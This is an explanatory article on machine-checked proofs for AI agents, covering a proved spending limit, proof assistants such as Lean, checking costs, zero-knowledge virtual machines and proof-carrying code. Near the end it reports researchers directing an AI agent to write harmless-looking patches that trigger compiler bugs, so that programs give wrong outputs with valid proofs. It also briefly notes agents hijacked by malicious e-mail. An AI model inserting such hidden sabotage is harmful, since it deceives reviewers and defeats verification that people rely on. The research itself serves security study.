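# Machine-checked proofs about AI agents, and why they are cheap to recheck

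## What does it mean to prove that a program obeys a rule?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a precisely stated rule. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers (programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions) and the cryptographic code inside web browsers. Some researchers now propose applying it to AI agents, programs in which an AI model acts on someone's behalf, for instance by sending e-mail or paying for a hotel.

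### Programs, tests and specifications

A program takes an input, such as a number a user types or a message from another machine, and carries out instructions on it. The program's state is everything it holds in memory at a given moment while it runs, such as the balance of each account in a bank's program. A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what the program must or must not do. "No balance ever falls below zero" becomes a specification once someone defines "balance" and "ever" in terms of the program's state.

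A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Strictly, it shows nothing about other inputs, and most programs have far too many to try. If a program accepts payments of up to 2,000 euros, counted in cents, then ten payments in a row can arrive in about 10⁵³ different ways. A proof instead reasons about a letter that stands for any input, much as school algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying out numbers. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with machine-checked proofs, say that tests can show that bugs are present, while a proof can show that they are absent. A proof rules out only bugs that violate the specification, so what it guarantees depends on which specification the engineers choose.

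Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, describes three styles of specification in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, including full functional correctness and isolation. Full functional correctness specifies exactly what the program must compute, which for a payment program would include every payee, amount and ledger entry. It often takes the most work to prove, because the proof relies on insights about the code that even other programmers would not find obvious. Isolation lets a component compute any result but restricts it to the memory, files or accounts that the rest of the system gave it. Programming languages such as Java and Rust enforce one version of isolation, memory safety, largely automatically.

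Information flow concerns secrets, and Chlipala treats it under the heading of side channels, such as the time a computation takes. A secret, say a card number, must not influence anything that outsiders can observe. This rule has an unusual logical form, because it compares two runs of the program. Take two starting states s and t that agree on everything public and differ only in the secret. What outsiders see must then be the same in both cases:

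public(s) = public(t) → visible(run(s)) = visible(run(t))

seL4 has proofs of all three kinds, covering about 10,000 lines of code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved functional correctness: the C code always strictly follows an abstract description of what the system should do. Later proofs added integrity, which means that no application changes data without authorisation, and confidentiality, which means that none learns another's information without authorisation. The confidentiality result is narrower than it sounds. As seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains, it covers only the channels that appear in the mathematical model of the hardware, and the developers know that the model leaves some out.

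### A spending limit, proved

Suppose an agent arranges a trip and may spend at most 2,000 euros, fees included. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, use this budget in a longer example; reduced to its core, the problem has a single number in its state. The AI model decides what to buy and requests a payment. A few lines of ordinary software stand between the request and the bank:

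```
spent = 0

on request pay(amount):
    if spent + amount <= LIMIT:
        spent = spent + amount
        send(amount)
    else:
        refuse()
```

Write s for the total spent, L for the limit and a for the requested amount, all in whole cents. One request changes the total from s to step(s, a), where

step(s, a) = s + a if s + a ≤ L, and step(s, a) = s otherwise.

The total starts at s₀ = 0. Requests a₁, a₂, …, aₙ then produce s₁ = step(s₀, a₁), s₂ = step(s₁, a₂) and so on. The specification is:

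for every limit L ≥ 0, every n and every list of requests a₁, …, aₙ: sₙ ≤ L.

The proof uses induction, a method for proving a claim about lists of every length. The first step is to prove that the claim holds before any request arrives, and the second is to prove that one more request cannot break it.

Before any request, the total is 0, and 0 ≤ L. Now suppose that s ≤ L and a request a arrives. The code checks whether s + a ≤ L. If it is, the new total is s + a, which is within the limit. If it isn't, the code refuses the request and the total stays at s, which is also within the limit. So the limit holds after one request, then after two, and so on for any number of requests.

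Each of these small claims is a proof obligation, a logical statement that someone must prove to show that the program meets its specification. The property s ≤ L is an invariant, meaning that every step preserves it. In the general form given by Ciliberto and colleagues, C is the constraint, and D(i, s, s′) means that an action with input i may take the system from state s to state s′. The obligation is that C(s′) holds for every s′ that D allows.

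The argument contains no assumption about the AI model. The total stays within the limit whether the requests come from a careful assistant, a confused one, or one hijacked by a malicious e-mail.

### Where the proof of a faulty version stops

Suppose the programmer checks the price of a purchase but forgets that the bank adds a fee f. The new total is s + a + f, so the obligation becomes s + a + f ≤ L. The check only establishes that s + a ≤ L, which does not imply it. The missing fee also suggests a case where the program breaks the rule. With 1,990 euros already spent, a payment of 10 euros passes the check, but a fee of 2 euros takes the total to 2,002, which is over the limit.

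A subtler fault occurs in real agents, which often start several sub-agents at once. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, along with related reports of missing budget controls. In 11 entries of the catalogue, the software checks the limit, makes a paid call to an AI model, and records the cost only when the call returns. Khan reproduced this pattern with three sub-agents sharing a cap of 60 cost units. The software estimated each call at 31 units, and each actually cost 23. All three checks ran while the recorded total was still 0, so all three passed, and the agents spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, but the runs were nearly deterministic, so the result demonstrates the mechanism and should not be read as a failure rate.

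An attempt to prove that the code obeys the rule fails at the step where the code records the cost. If the estimate and the actual cost are both a, recording raises the total from s to s + a, so the proof must show that s + a ≤ L. The earlier check established only that r + a ≤ L, where r was the total at the time of the check. Other calls may have raised the total since then, so the check doesn't guarantee that s + a ≤ L. A test could easily miss this error. Khan found that the faulty code overshot only when the three calls together cost more than the cap, so a tester who set the cap at 100 would have seen nothing wrong.

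To fix this, the software reserves money when it checks a request. The state now includes two numbers, s for money spent and p for money reserved. A request passes only if s + p + a ≤ L, and if it passes, p rises by a in the same indivisible step. When the call finishes, the software moves its cost from p to s and releases the rest of the reservation. The invariant to prove is s + p ≤ L. Reserving money preserves it because of the check. Finishing a call preserves it because s + p does not grow, provided that the call costs no more than its reservation. Since s is never larger than s + p, the original limit s ≤ L follows.

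The programmer had to prove more than the rule required, because s ≤ L at one step doesn't by itself imply s ≤ L at the next, so the induction fails without a stronger invariant. Finding that invariant is often the hard part of a proof about a program. Khan's repaired version, which uses a lock to make checking and reserving a single step, admitted one of the three calls and never exceeded the limit. Another version gave each sub-agent a fixed share of 20, less than the estimate of 31, so it refused every call. It obeyed the limit but was useless, which can happen when a specification only forbids things.

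### How a proof becomes a file

A reader can check the induction above by eye, but proofs about real programs are much longer and mostly tedious, and people make mistakes both writing and reading them. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs, and it checks every step. The best-known ones include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Lean's shared library now holds nearly 300,000 theorems, any of which can be cited in a new proof without being proved again.

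The idea that a proof can be an object with a fixed structure is about a century old. In David Hilbert's definition, as presented in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026), a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom, which is accepted at the outset, or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A computer can check such a list entry by entry, which is the basic reason checking is fast.

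Lean and Rocq store proofs in another form, as small programs. The principle behind this, "propositions as types", goes back to an observation by the logician Haskell Curry in 1934, which William Howard extended in 1969. Wadler tells the history in *Propositions as Types*. A type is a label for a kind of value, such as "number" or "text", and many compilers check before a program runs that no function receives a value of the wrong type. This everyday type checking can rule out some faults. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty budget code, and the compiler rejected all of them because Rust's types prevent two sub-agents from holding the same budget. Propositions as types goes much further by treating every logical statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type.

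| Statement | What counts as a proof of it |
|---|---|
| A and B | a pair: a proof of A together with a proof of B |
| A or B | a proof of one of them, with a mark showing which |
| A implies B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| for every x, P(x) | a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) |

The introductory tutorial for Lean contains a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". The proof is a function that takes a pair and returns its two items in the opposite order. A proof by induction is a function that calls itself. For the spending limit, the function takes a list of requests and a proof that the starting total is within the limit. If the list is empty, it returns the proof it received. Otherwise it uses the two cases above, payment or refusal, to build a proof that the total after the first request is within the limit, and calls itself on the rest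 of the list. The function works for every list, so the theorem holds for every list. Functions used as proofs must always finish, because one that ran forever could count as a proof of anything. The computer checks the proof by checking that the function has the right type.

People have to read and agree on the statement being proved. The proof itself can come from anywhere, including an AI system that nobody trusts. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), alone decides whether to accept the proof. According to the course notes *Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean*, the kernel would still check the finished proof independently even if the rest of Lean, including its library and the commands that help users assemble proofs, were full of bugs.

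A kernel cannot check whether a statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People discover this kind of error when nobody manages to prove the statement. If a statement is true but too weak, it can be proved without anyone noticing the mistake. For example, if an engineer wrote "no single payment exceeds L" instead of the rule about the total, the kernel would accept a correct proof of it for a program that makes a hundred payments of 2,000 euros.

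### The parts of an AI agent

*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between AI agents on blockchains, separates the language model, which generates candidate actions, from the software that interprets its output, runs tools and manages memory. This software, called the harness, is ordinary code and would include the spending check above. Engineers can write specifications for it and prove them by the methods just described, but the proof is about a mathematical description of the harness. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to prove properties of an agent's long-term memory, states that the kernel's check does not establish that the description matches the harness in use.

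The language model is technically also a program, but its behaviour, including which hotel it picks, comes from billions of numbers set in training rather than from code a programmer wrote. Nobody has defined in formal logic what makes a choice of hotel sensible. The bank and the hotel are outside the agent, so a proof can only include assumptions about how they respond.

In the series Structure and Guarantees, Chlipala proposes that AI agents should come with machine-checked proofs that they meet agreed specifications. Anyone can recheck these proofs without trusting the agent's builder. An automated search for better agents could use the same check to select which candidates to keep.

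## Why is a proof cheap to check when it is hard to find?

In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number, by a method that gave no hint of its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2⁶⁷ − 1

A theorem about numbers of this kind narrows the search to candidates of the form 134k + 1, but the smaller factor is still the 1,445,580th candidate. Checking Cole's answer takes one multiplication, which by hand means 108 single-digit products and some addition. The check doesn't depend on how Cole found the factors.

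Computer scientists call a piece of data a certificate if it makes a claim easy to confirm, even though the data itself may be hard to find. A formal proof is a certificate for the claim that a statement follows from the axioms.

### A proof in seven lines

For the software that enforces the spending limit, let P mean "the software sends the payment", Q "the check passed" and R "the new total is within the limit". Suppose someone has already proved P → Q and Q → R, where the arrow means "implies". The goal is to prove P → R, meaning that whenever the software sends a payment, the new total is within the limit.

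A very small logic is enough for this. It has two axiom patterns, in which any statements may stand for X, Y and Z, and one rule:

- K: X → (Y → X)
- S: (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z))
- Rule: from X and X → Y, conclude Y.

K expresses that a true statement stays true under any further assumption. S lets two facts that both depend on X combine into one.

| Line | Statement | Reason given | What the checker does |
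|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q → R | known | finds it in the list of known statements |
| 2 | (Q → R) → (P → (Q → R)) | K | reads X as Q → R and Y as P, and confirms that both copies of X match |
| 3 | P → (Q → R) | rule, lines 1 and 2 | confirms that line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 3 |
| 4 | (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R)) | S | reads X, Y and Z as P, Q and R, and confirms that all copies match |
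| 5 | (P → Q) → (P → R) | rule, lines 3 and 4 | confirms that line 4 consists of line 3, an arrow and line 5 |
| 6 | P → Q | known | finds it in the list of known statements |
| 7 | P → R | rule, lines 6 and 5 | confirms that line 5 consists of line 6, an arrow and line 7 |

The checker only compares symbols, so it needs no information about payments. If someone changed line 7 to R → P, the comparison with line 5 would fail and the checker would reject the file at that line.

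The checking time follows from the table. Suppose a proof has n lines, each at most m symbols long. To check an axiom, the program reads one line. To check a use of the rule, it compares the current line with the two lines cited, reading at most 3m symbols. The whole check therefore takes at most about 3nm steps, and doubling the number of lines doubles the time. For 10,000 lines of 100 symbols each, that is three million steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

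### Why the search is harder

The checker reads line 2 from the file, but whoever wrote the proof had to think of it. K has infinitely many instances to choose from, and the goal P → R doesn't mention Q. Larger proofs need ideas that are harder to find, such as the stronger invariant s + p ≤ L that repaired the budget code.

To find a proof, a computer could try every possible text in order of length. The seven statements above contain 65 symbols, drawn from six characters (three letters, an arrow and two brackets), and there are about 4 × 10⁵⁰ texts of that length. Real search programs are much more efficient because they work backwards from the goal and discard hopeless branches, but the number of choices still multiplies with each step.

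If a statement has a proof, trying every text will eventually turn it up. If it has none, the search never ends, and no general method can distinguish a hopeless search from one that needs another hour. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. First-order logic includes "for every" and "there exists", which specifications of programs can hardly do without. (The toy logic above lacks them, and an algorithm can decide it.)

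This result also means that no computable formula can bound the length of a statement's shortest proof based on the statement's length. If one could, a computer could decide whether a statement is provable by trying every text up to that length. Checking a proof is fast relative to the proof's length, but a short statement may have only very long proofs.

The search for a proof becomes finite if we ask only whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Here, the certificate is the proof itself. In a 1956 letter, Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how hard this problem is. Nobody knows a method that always finds such proofs in polynomial time. Whether one exists depends on the P versus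 NP question, which is still open.

A rejection carries much less information than an acceptance. It shows only that the file the checker was given is not a proof. The program may still satisfy the rule, and someone may later find a proof that it does.

### Keeping the checker small

Cheap checking is worth little if the checker itself is wrong, so designers try to keep the part that decides small. In the early 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues built a proof assistant called LCF around this idea. It relies on an abstract type, a kind of value that only a fixed set of functions can create. For the toy logic, three functions would be enough:

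```
K(X, Y):      return Theorem( X → (Y → X) )
S(X, Y, Z):   return Theorem( (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z)) )
MP(s, t):     if t has the form s → Y:   return Theorem( Y )
              otherwise:                 fail
```

These lines are the kernel. Other code, perhaps a search program of many thousands of lines, may call the kernel's functions in any order, but only those functions can produce a value of type Theorem. A bug in the search program can therefore waste time but can't produce a false theorem. The computer can also discard each step once it has the result, so it doesn't need memory to store the proof. Isabelle and the HOL family of systems still work this way.

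The other tradition goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began a system called Automath in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets what is now called the de Bruijn criterion if it outputs the complete proof as an object that a small, separate program can check. Lean and Rocq do this, so anyone who distrusts them can write their own checker.

Lawrence Paulson, who first developed Isabelle, thinks these stored proofs are not worth keeping. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares them to a spare car towed everywhere in case of a breakdown, and he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He also argues that the systems that store proofs have larger kernels, because their logics build in recursive functions and data types as basic rules. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few axioms and let people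 derive the rest outside the kernel, though he admits that doing so is laborious.

Stored proofs do take up a lot of space. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, takes up 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines when exported as a proof object, about 45 lines for each line of source code, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. But Paulson's argument is weaker when the proof comes from a stranger. With an LCF-style system, the receiver has to run the stranger's proof-building code to check the result, whereas a stored proof requires only a checker, which the receiver can choose. Both Lean's kernel and a second checker accepted a false proof in July 2026, but de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, found that the proof relied on a different bug in each and that the second checker was a week out of date.

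A proof checker can be a small program. The blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* reports that a checker for proofs from Otter, an older automatic prover with a simple logic, takes 362 lines. It also reports that the core of a Lean checker written in Rust takes over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. A careful programmer can read the whole Lean checker in a few days, but nobody could read the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, in that time.

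People have written their own Lean checkers. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of these checkers, listed 36 in late 2026, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. It tests them on 150 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. Lean's official kernel classifies all of these correctly. The checker rpylean is one of the fastest, but it accepts four of the invalid proofs.

### Measured checking times

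The arena's figures make it possible to test whether checking time really follows length. Its times are CPU times computed from the number of instructions, at a fixed rate of six billion per second, and so ignore any gain from using several processor cores. For the official kernel they look like this:

| What the kernel checks | Size of the exported proof | Time | Seconds per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
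| Lean's most basic definitions | 3.6 MB | 0.38 s | 0.11 |
| Lean's standard library | 557 MB | 1.85 min | 0.20 |
| CSLib, a computer science library | 2.3 GB | 9.43 min | 0.25 |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 0.34 |
| A stress test, "proj-applied-struct" | 0.11 MB | 14.0 s | 127 |

Mathlib is about 1,600 times as large as the basic definitions and takes about 5,300 times as long to check. Checking time is therefore roughly proportional to size for the libraries, though the time per megabyte rises by a factor of three. The stress test does not follow this pattern at all.

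Lean's kernel can compute as well as compare symbols. In Lean's logic, two expressions count as the same if they compute to the same value. Cole's factorisation therefore has a one-word proof in Lean, `rfl` (for "reflexivity"), and the kernel does the multiplication when it checks the proof. In the toy logic, extended with arithmetic, someone would have to write out the reasoning for every digit. Computation makes proofs far shorter, but it also means that their length no longer limits how long they take to check, since a one-line proof can require a calculation that runs for a week. The library figures look modest partly because people who write libraries avoid such proofs. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, warns that sufficiently complicated proofs can make a type checker use vast amounts of memory.

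A better checker often shortens the check. The fastest one in the arena, nano-lean, finishes the 14-second stress test in about a thousandth of a second and checks all of Mathlib in 63 seconds of CPU time. Chris Bailey's checker, nanoda, takes about half as long as the official kernel to check Mathlib. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), he attributed this to nanoda having a single purpose, which allows simpler data structures and memory management.

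A checker can come with a proof of its own correctness and still be fast. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* described a checker written in Lean so that people could prove theorems about it, and it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. A more recent checker, con-leche, already has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Breitner, who created con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

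Checking a proof of ordinary size, such as one about an agent's harness, should take seconds or less. The first programs to carry their own proofs were small network filters in the 1990s, and those proofs took milliseconds to check.

### Proofs that are simply enormous

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no triple such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5², is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A list of 7,824 colours is enough to confirm the first result. To prove the second, the solver had to rule out every colouring, and its proof came to almost 200 terabytes. A checker whose running time is proportional to the proof's length still has to process all of it.

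Proving that a program meets its specification is usually like proving that a problem has no solution, because the proof must rule out every counterexample. For a spending limit, it must show that no list of requests takes the total over the limit. That proof is short only because induction covers all lists at once. If nobody finds such an argument, a solver may have to split the problem into a huge number of cases, and the certificate grows with the number of cases.

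Lean proofs are also growing quickly. De Moura mentions one repository of more than 50 million lines and proposals for mathematical libraries of over a billion. He concedes that the current way of exporting proofs to external checkers does not scale to that size. He and his colleagues are working on compact binary formats and on incremental checking, which would recheck only what has changed.

### Replaying a proof and recompiling it

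People mostly write Lean proofs as scripts, which are lists of commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction". Each command runs a small search, and together the commands build the proof object that the kernel checks. Compiling a script repeats those searches, while replaying skips them and has the kernel recheck the existing proof object.

Checking a proof can take much less time than constructing it. In a breakdown of Mathlib's build time that Lean's developers presented in 2024, the kernel, which checks the finished proofs, accounted for about 4%. Typeclass inference, the search for background facts such as which kind of addition a plus sign stands for, took 45%. Simplification and other proof commands took another 27%. On these figures, someone with the compiled library could recheck it in a small fraction of the time it takes to build. Lean now includes a tool, `leanchecker`, that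 rechecks compiled files.

Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The receiver writes the theorem statement. Comparator then compiles the submitted script in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. It exports the proof object and replays it outside the sandbox through Lean's kernel, another checker or both. This is thorough, but the receiver has to run the search again to compile the script.

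The largest example so far shows how much computing power a check can take. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in eleven days. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem at Imperial College London, to look at it. Buzzard writes on his blog, Xena, that he put the files into a sandbox on his own machine, started compiling and very quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

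Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes an assessment by Claude that puts a clean build at 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine of that size, or about 560 core-hours if all 96 cores were busy throughout. Much of this work has little to do with the mathematics. The agents proved each theorem in isolation, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are verbatim copies of lines elsewhere. Some 11,700 files override Lean's normal limit on how long a command may compute, raising it by a factor of up to 2,000 or, in a few cases, removing it entirely. Buzzard's computer therefore failed at compilation, which includes all the searching. Anthropic also had comparator replay the entire proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda accepted it too, but the company gives no separate times for these checks.

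Six hours on a large server is still much less time than human refereeing takes. Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, recalls that Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. Two months into the first review, a question from one of the experts exposed a gap that took a year to close. However, the need for a large server does count against the idea that anybody can recheck any proof at home.

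Scripts can also break when Lean and its libraries change. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof to a Lean version three releases newer, with the matching Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. A proof object that includes all the definitions it relies on doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how the search commands behave. Anyone who wants others to be able to recheck a proof years later with little effort has good reason to send the object along with the script.

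Splitting up the work also helps. Prove2Me, the platform on which Claude's agents worked, compiled each theorem separately, using only the statements of the theorems it relied on. Many machines can share such a job, and changing one proof leaves the others valid as long as the statements stay the same. But separate checks don't show that the pieces fit together, since two theorems might each rely on the other. Before calling the theorem proved, the team rebuilt everything outside the platform and compiled it as a single project.

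### When no proof is left to check

Some verification tools do not produce a proof object. Dafny and F*, two programming languages designed for verification, send their proof obligations to a solver, which decides logical formulas automatically. When an obligation holds, the solver typically returns only that result. To recheck it, someone has to solve the problem again and trust the whole solver, which is far larger than a kernel.

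For simple formulas this hardly matters. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Amazon's cloud division runs solvers a billion times a day for the security controls of its storage service. For harder formulas, the running time becomes unpredictable. Langley finds it very easy to write something in F* that keeps the solver running for hours, with no sign of whether it will ever finish. The developers of Lean describe a related problem with Z3, a well-known solver. In proofs about whole programs, minor edits to the code could break a proof that had worked before.

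Solvers can keep records, such as the 200-terabyte proof. Lean's `grind` command combines the two approaches more fully. It searches with solver techniques, then outputs an ordinary proof that the kernel can check.

### Letting someone else run the checker

A receiver whose computer is too small to check a proof, as Buzzard's was, can rely on a check that someone else has run. The simplest arrangement is a signed verdict, in which a trusted organisation runs the checker and publishes a digital signature covering a fingerprint of the program, the statement proved and the checker's answer. Verifying the signature takes well under a millisecond, however long the proof is.

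But a signature only shows who issued the verdict. Chlipala points out in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* that signed software may come from a malicious author, or from an honest one who has been hacked or made a mistake. The same is true of signed verdicts. Receivers can ask for matching verdicts from several organisations that use different kernels, but then they are trusting institutions again, which proofs were supposed to make unnecessary. Even Buzzard's check depended a little on Anthropic, the party he was checking, because it supplied the machine.

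Cryptography makes it possible to delegate without that trust. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, produces a short proof that a particular program ran correctly and gave a particular output. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) describe the steps in *Proving the Wrong Program*. A developer writes the program in an ordinary language, usually Rust, and compiles it for the simple processor that the zkVM imitates. The zkVM runs the program, records every instruction and memory access, and computes a cryptographic proof from this record. A dishonest party has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false claim. The receiver checks the proof against the public inputs, the output and an identifier of the compiled program. This check typically takes much less computation than running the program again.

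If the program is a proof checker, it can output "accepted" along with the statement and a fingerprint of the code the statement is about. The receiver then needs neither the original proof nor a large computer, so the sender can keep the proof secret. Google used SP1, a popular zkVM, to support claims about quantum computer attacks on cryptography without revealing its improved designs.

This convenience requires more work from the sender. The work of producing the cryptographic proof grows with the number of instructions the checker executes. At the arena's fixed rate, the official kernel executes about 12 trillion instructions to check Mathlib, and nano-lean executes about 380 billion. Let c be the work of running the checker once, and suppose that producing the proof takes k times as much work while verifying it takes almost none. One proof for m receivers takes about kc, whereas m separate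 checks take mc, so delegation saves work overall only if m is greater than k. If k were 10,000, a proof for ten thousand receivers would take about as much work as separate checks. It could still be worthwhile for a smaller group whose devices can't run the check at all.

Running the checker in a zkVM also adds a possible source of error, the compiler. The cryptographic proof is about the compiled program, so if the compiler translates the checker incorrectly, the zkVM will produce a valid proof that a faulty checker ran. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known bugs of this kind in the Rust compiler and in LLVM, the toolkit it builds on. On SP1, 48 of them made a test program commit to a wrong output, and on another zkVM, Jolt, 46 did. Existing software rarely triggered the bugs by accident. When the researchers built 13 real programs with faulty and repaired compilers, the compiled programs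 were identical, byte for byte, in 447 of 552 comparisons. In the other 105, either the code was the same or the outputs agreed on every input they tried.

Deliberate attacks worked better. The researchers asked an AI agent to write harmless-looking improvements to 20 SP1 projects that would trigger a known compiler bug, and it succeeded in 11 of them, at about $40 per project. In an image editor, the changed program was supposed to darken a photograph but returned it unaltered, with a valid proof that it had run correctly. The source code contained no mistake for a reviewer to find. Four of the agent's 12 successful patches led to wrong outputs like this one, which in a proof checker could mean accepting a false proof. The other eight made the program fail on valid input, which in a proof checker would mean rejecting good proofs.

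Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a pipeline that translates cryptographic Rust code into Lean and uses AI provers to prove the resulting obligations. They applied it to building blocks of zkVMs. These proofs cover only the source code, so the compiler must still be trusted. Using two different compilers would reduce the risk that a compiler bug goes unnoticed. Lean now ships with con-ron, a Rust translation of the checker con-leche, for this reason. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's compiler and Rust's would both contain the same bug. Inside a zkVM, the sender could prove a run of each checker, but this would require two cryptographic proofs.

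## How does proof-carrying code let strangers exchange programs?

A packet filter is a small program that inspects each packet, or block of data, arriving from a network and selects the ones an application needs. Filters run fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious one could overwrite any other program's data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that programmers send a proof of safety with each filter, so that it could be run without trusting the programmer. They called such a package proof-carrying code.

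### From a safety policy to a formula

The exchange has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, the rules that all foreign code must obey.
2. The producer runs part of this policy, a program called the verification-condition generator, on the finished machine code. It outputs a formula that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the rules. The producer proves the formula and packs code and proof together.
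3. The receiver runs the same generator on the code that arrived, and checks that the enclosed proof really proves the resulting formula.
4. If it does, the receiver runs the code as often as it likes, without checking it again.

The policy also contains the axioms that a proof may use, along with a precondition that lists what the receiver guarantees whenever it starts the foreign code.

Necula and Lee work through a small example. An operating system keeps a table with one entry per user, consisting of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's code may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The system starts the code with the address of the tag in r0, one of the processor's registers (its built-in storage slots). If mem(a) stands for the contents of address a, the precondition is:

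readable(r0) and readable(r0 + 8) and (mem(r0) ≠ 0 → writable(r0 + 8))

The user's program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards, computing at each line a formula for what must hold for the rest of the run to be safe. For a load it adds the requirement that the address be readable, and for a store that it be writable. When an instruction changes a register, the generator replaces that register in the formula with its new value. At a branch, it keeps the requirements of both paths, each applying only under the condition for taking that path.

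| Line | Instruction | What must hold before this line |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | return | nothing |
| 6 | store r0 at address r1 | writable(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to line 7 | r2 ≠ 0 → writable(r1) |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | the same, since r0 doesn't occur in it |
| 3 | r2 := mem(r1 − 8) | readable(r1 − 8) and (mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 → writable(r1)) |
| 2 | r0 := mem(r0 + 8) | readable(r0 + 8) and everything from line 3 |
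| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | readable(r0 + 8) and readable(r0 + 8 − 8) and (mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 → writable(r0 + 8)) |

The proof must show that the precondition implies the formula at line 1 for every value of r0 and every state of memory. Once r0 + 8 − 8 is simplified to r0, each part of the formula appears word for word in the precondition. That simplification needs an axiom because 64-bit addition wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the precondition also states that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value. Necula and Lee's system found the proof automatically. Their checker, about five pages of C code, confirmed it in 1.4 milliseconds.

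### Why tampering is harmless

The receiver computes the formula from the code that actually arrived, so the package needs no seal against tampering. Suppose an attacker changes line 1 to add 16 instead of 8, so that the program writes into the next user's entry. The formula then requires writable(r0 + 16), which the enclosed proof doesn't establish. The attacker can't write a proof that does, because the precondition doesn't permit writing there. Altering the existing proof doesn't help either, since the checker accepts only a valid proof of the formula the receiver computed.

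Some changes still pass the check. If the attacker makes line 4 add 2 instead of 1, the formula stays the same and the old proof still fits. The receiver then runs a program that computes something its author never intended but accesses only the memory it is allowed to. The program is "harmless" in the sense that it follows the policy, which has no rule about what number ends up in the data word.

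### The packet-filter experiment

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha processor. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which guarantees that every filter finishes.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of package | Time to check |
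|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets (ordinary internet traffic) | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Producing one took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee describe as a toy. A programmer sometimes had to add a new fact about arithmetic to the prover.

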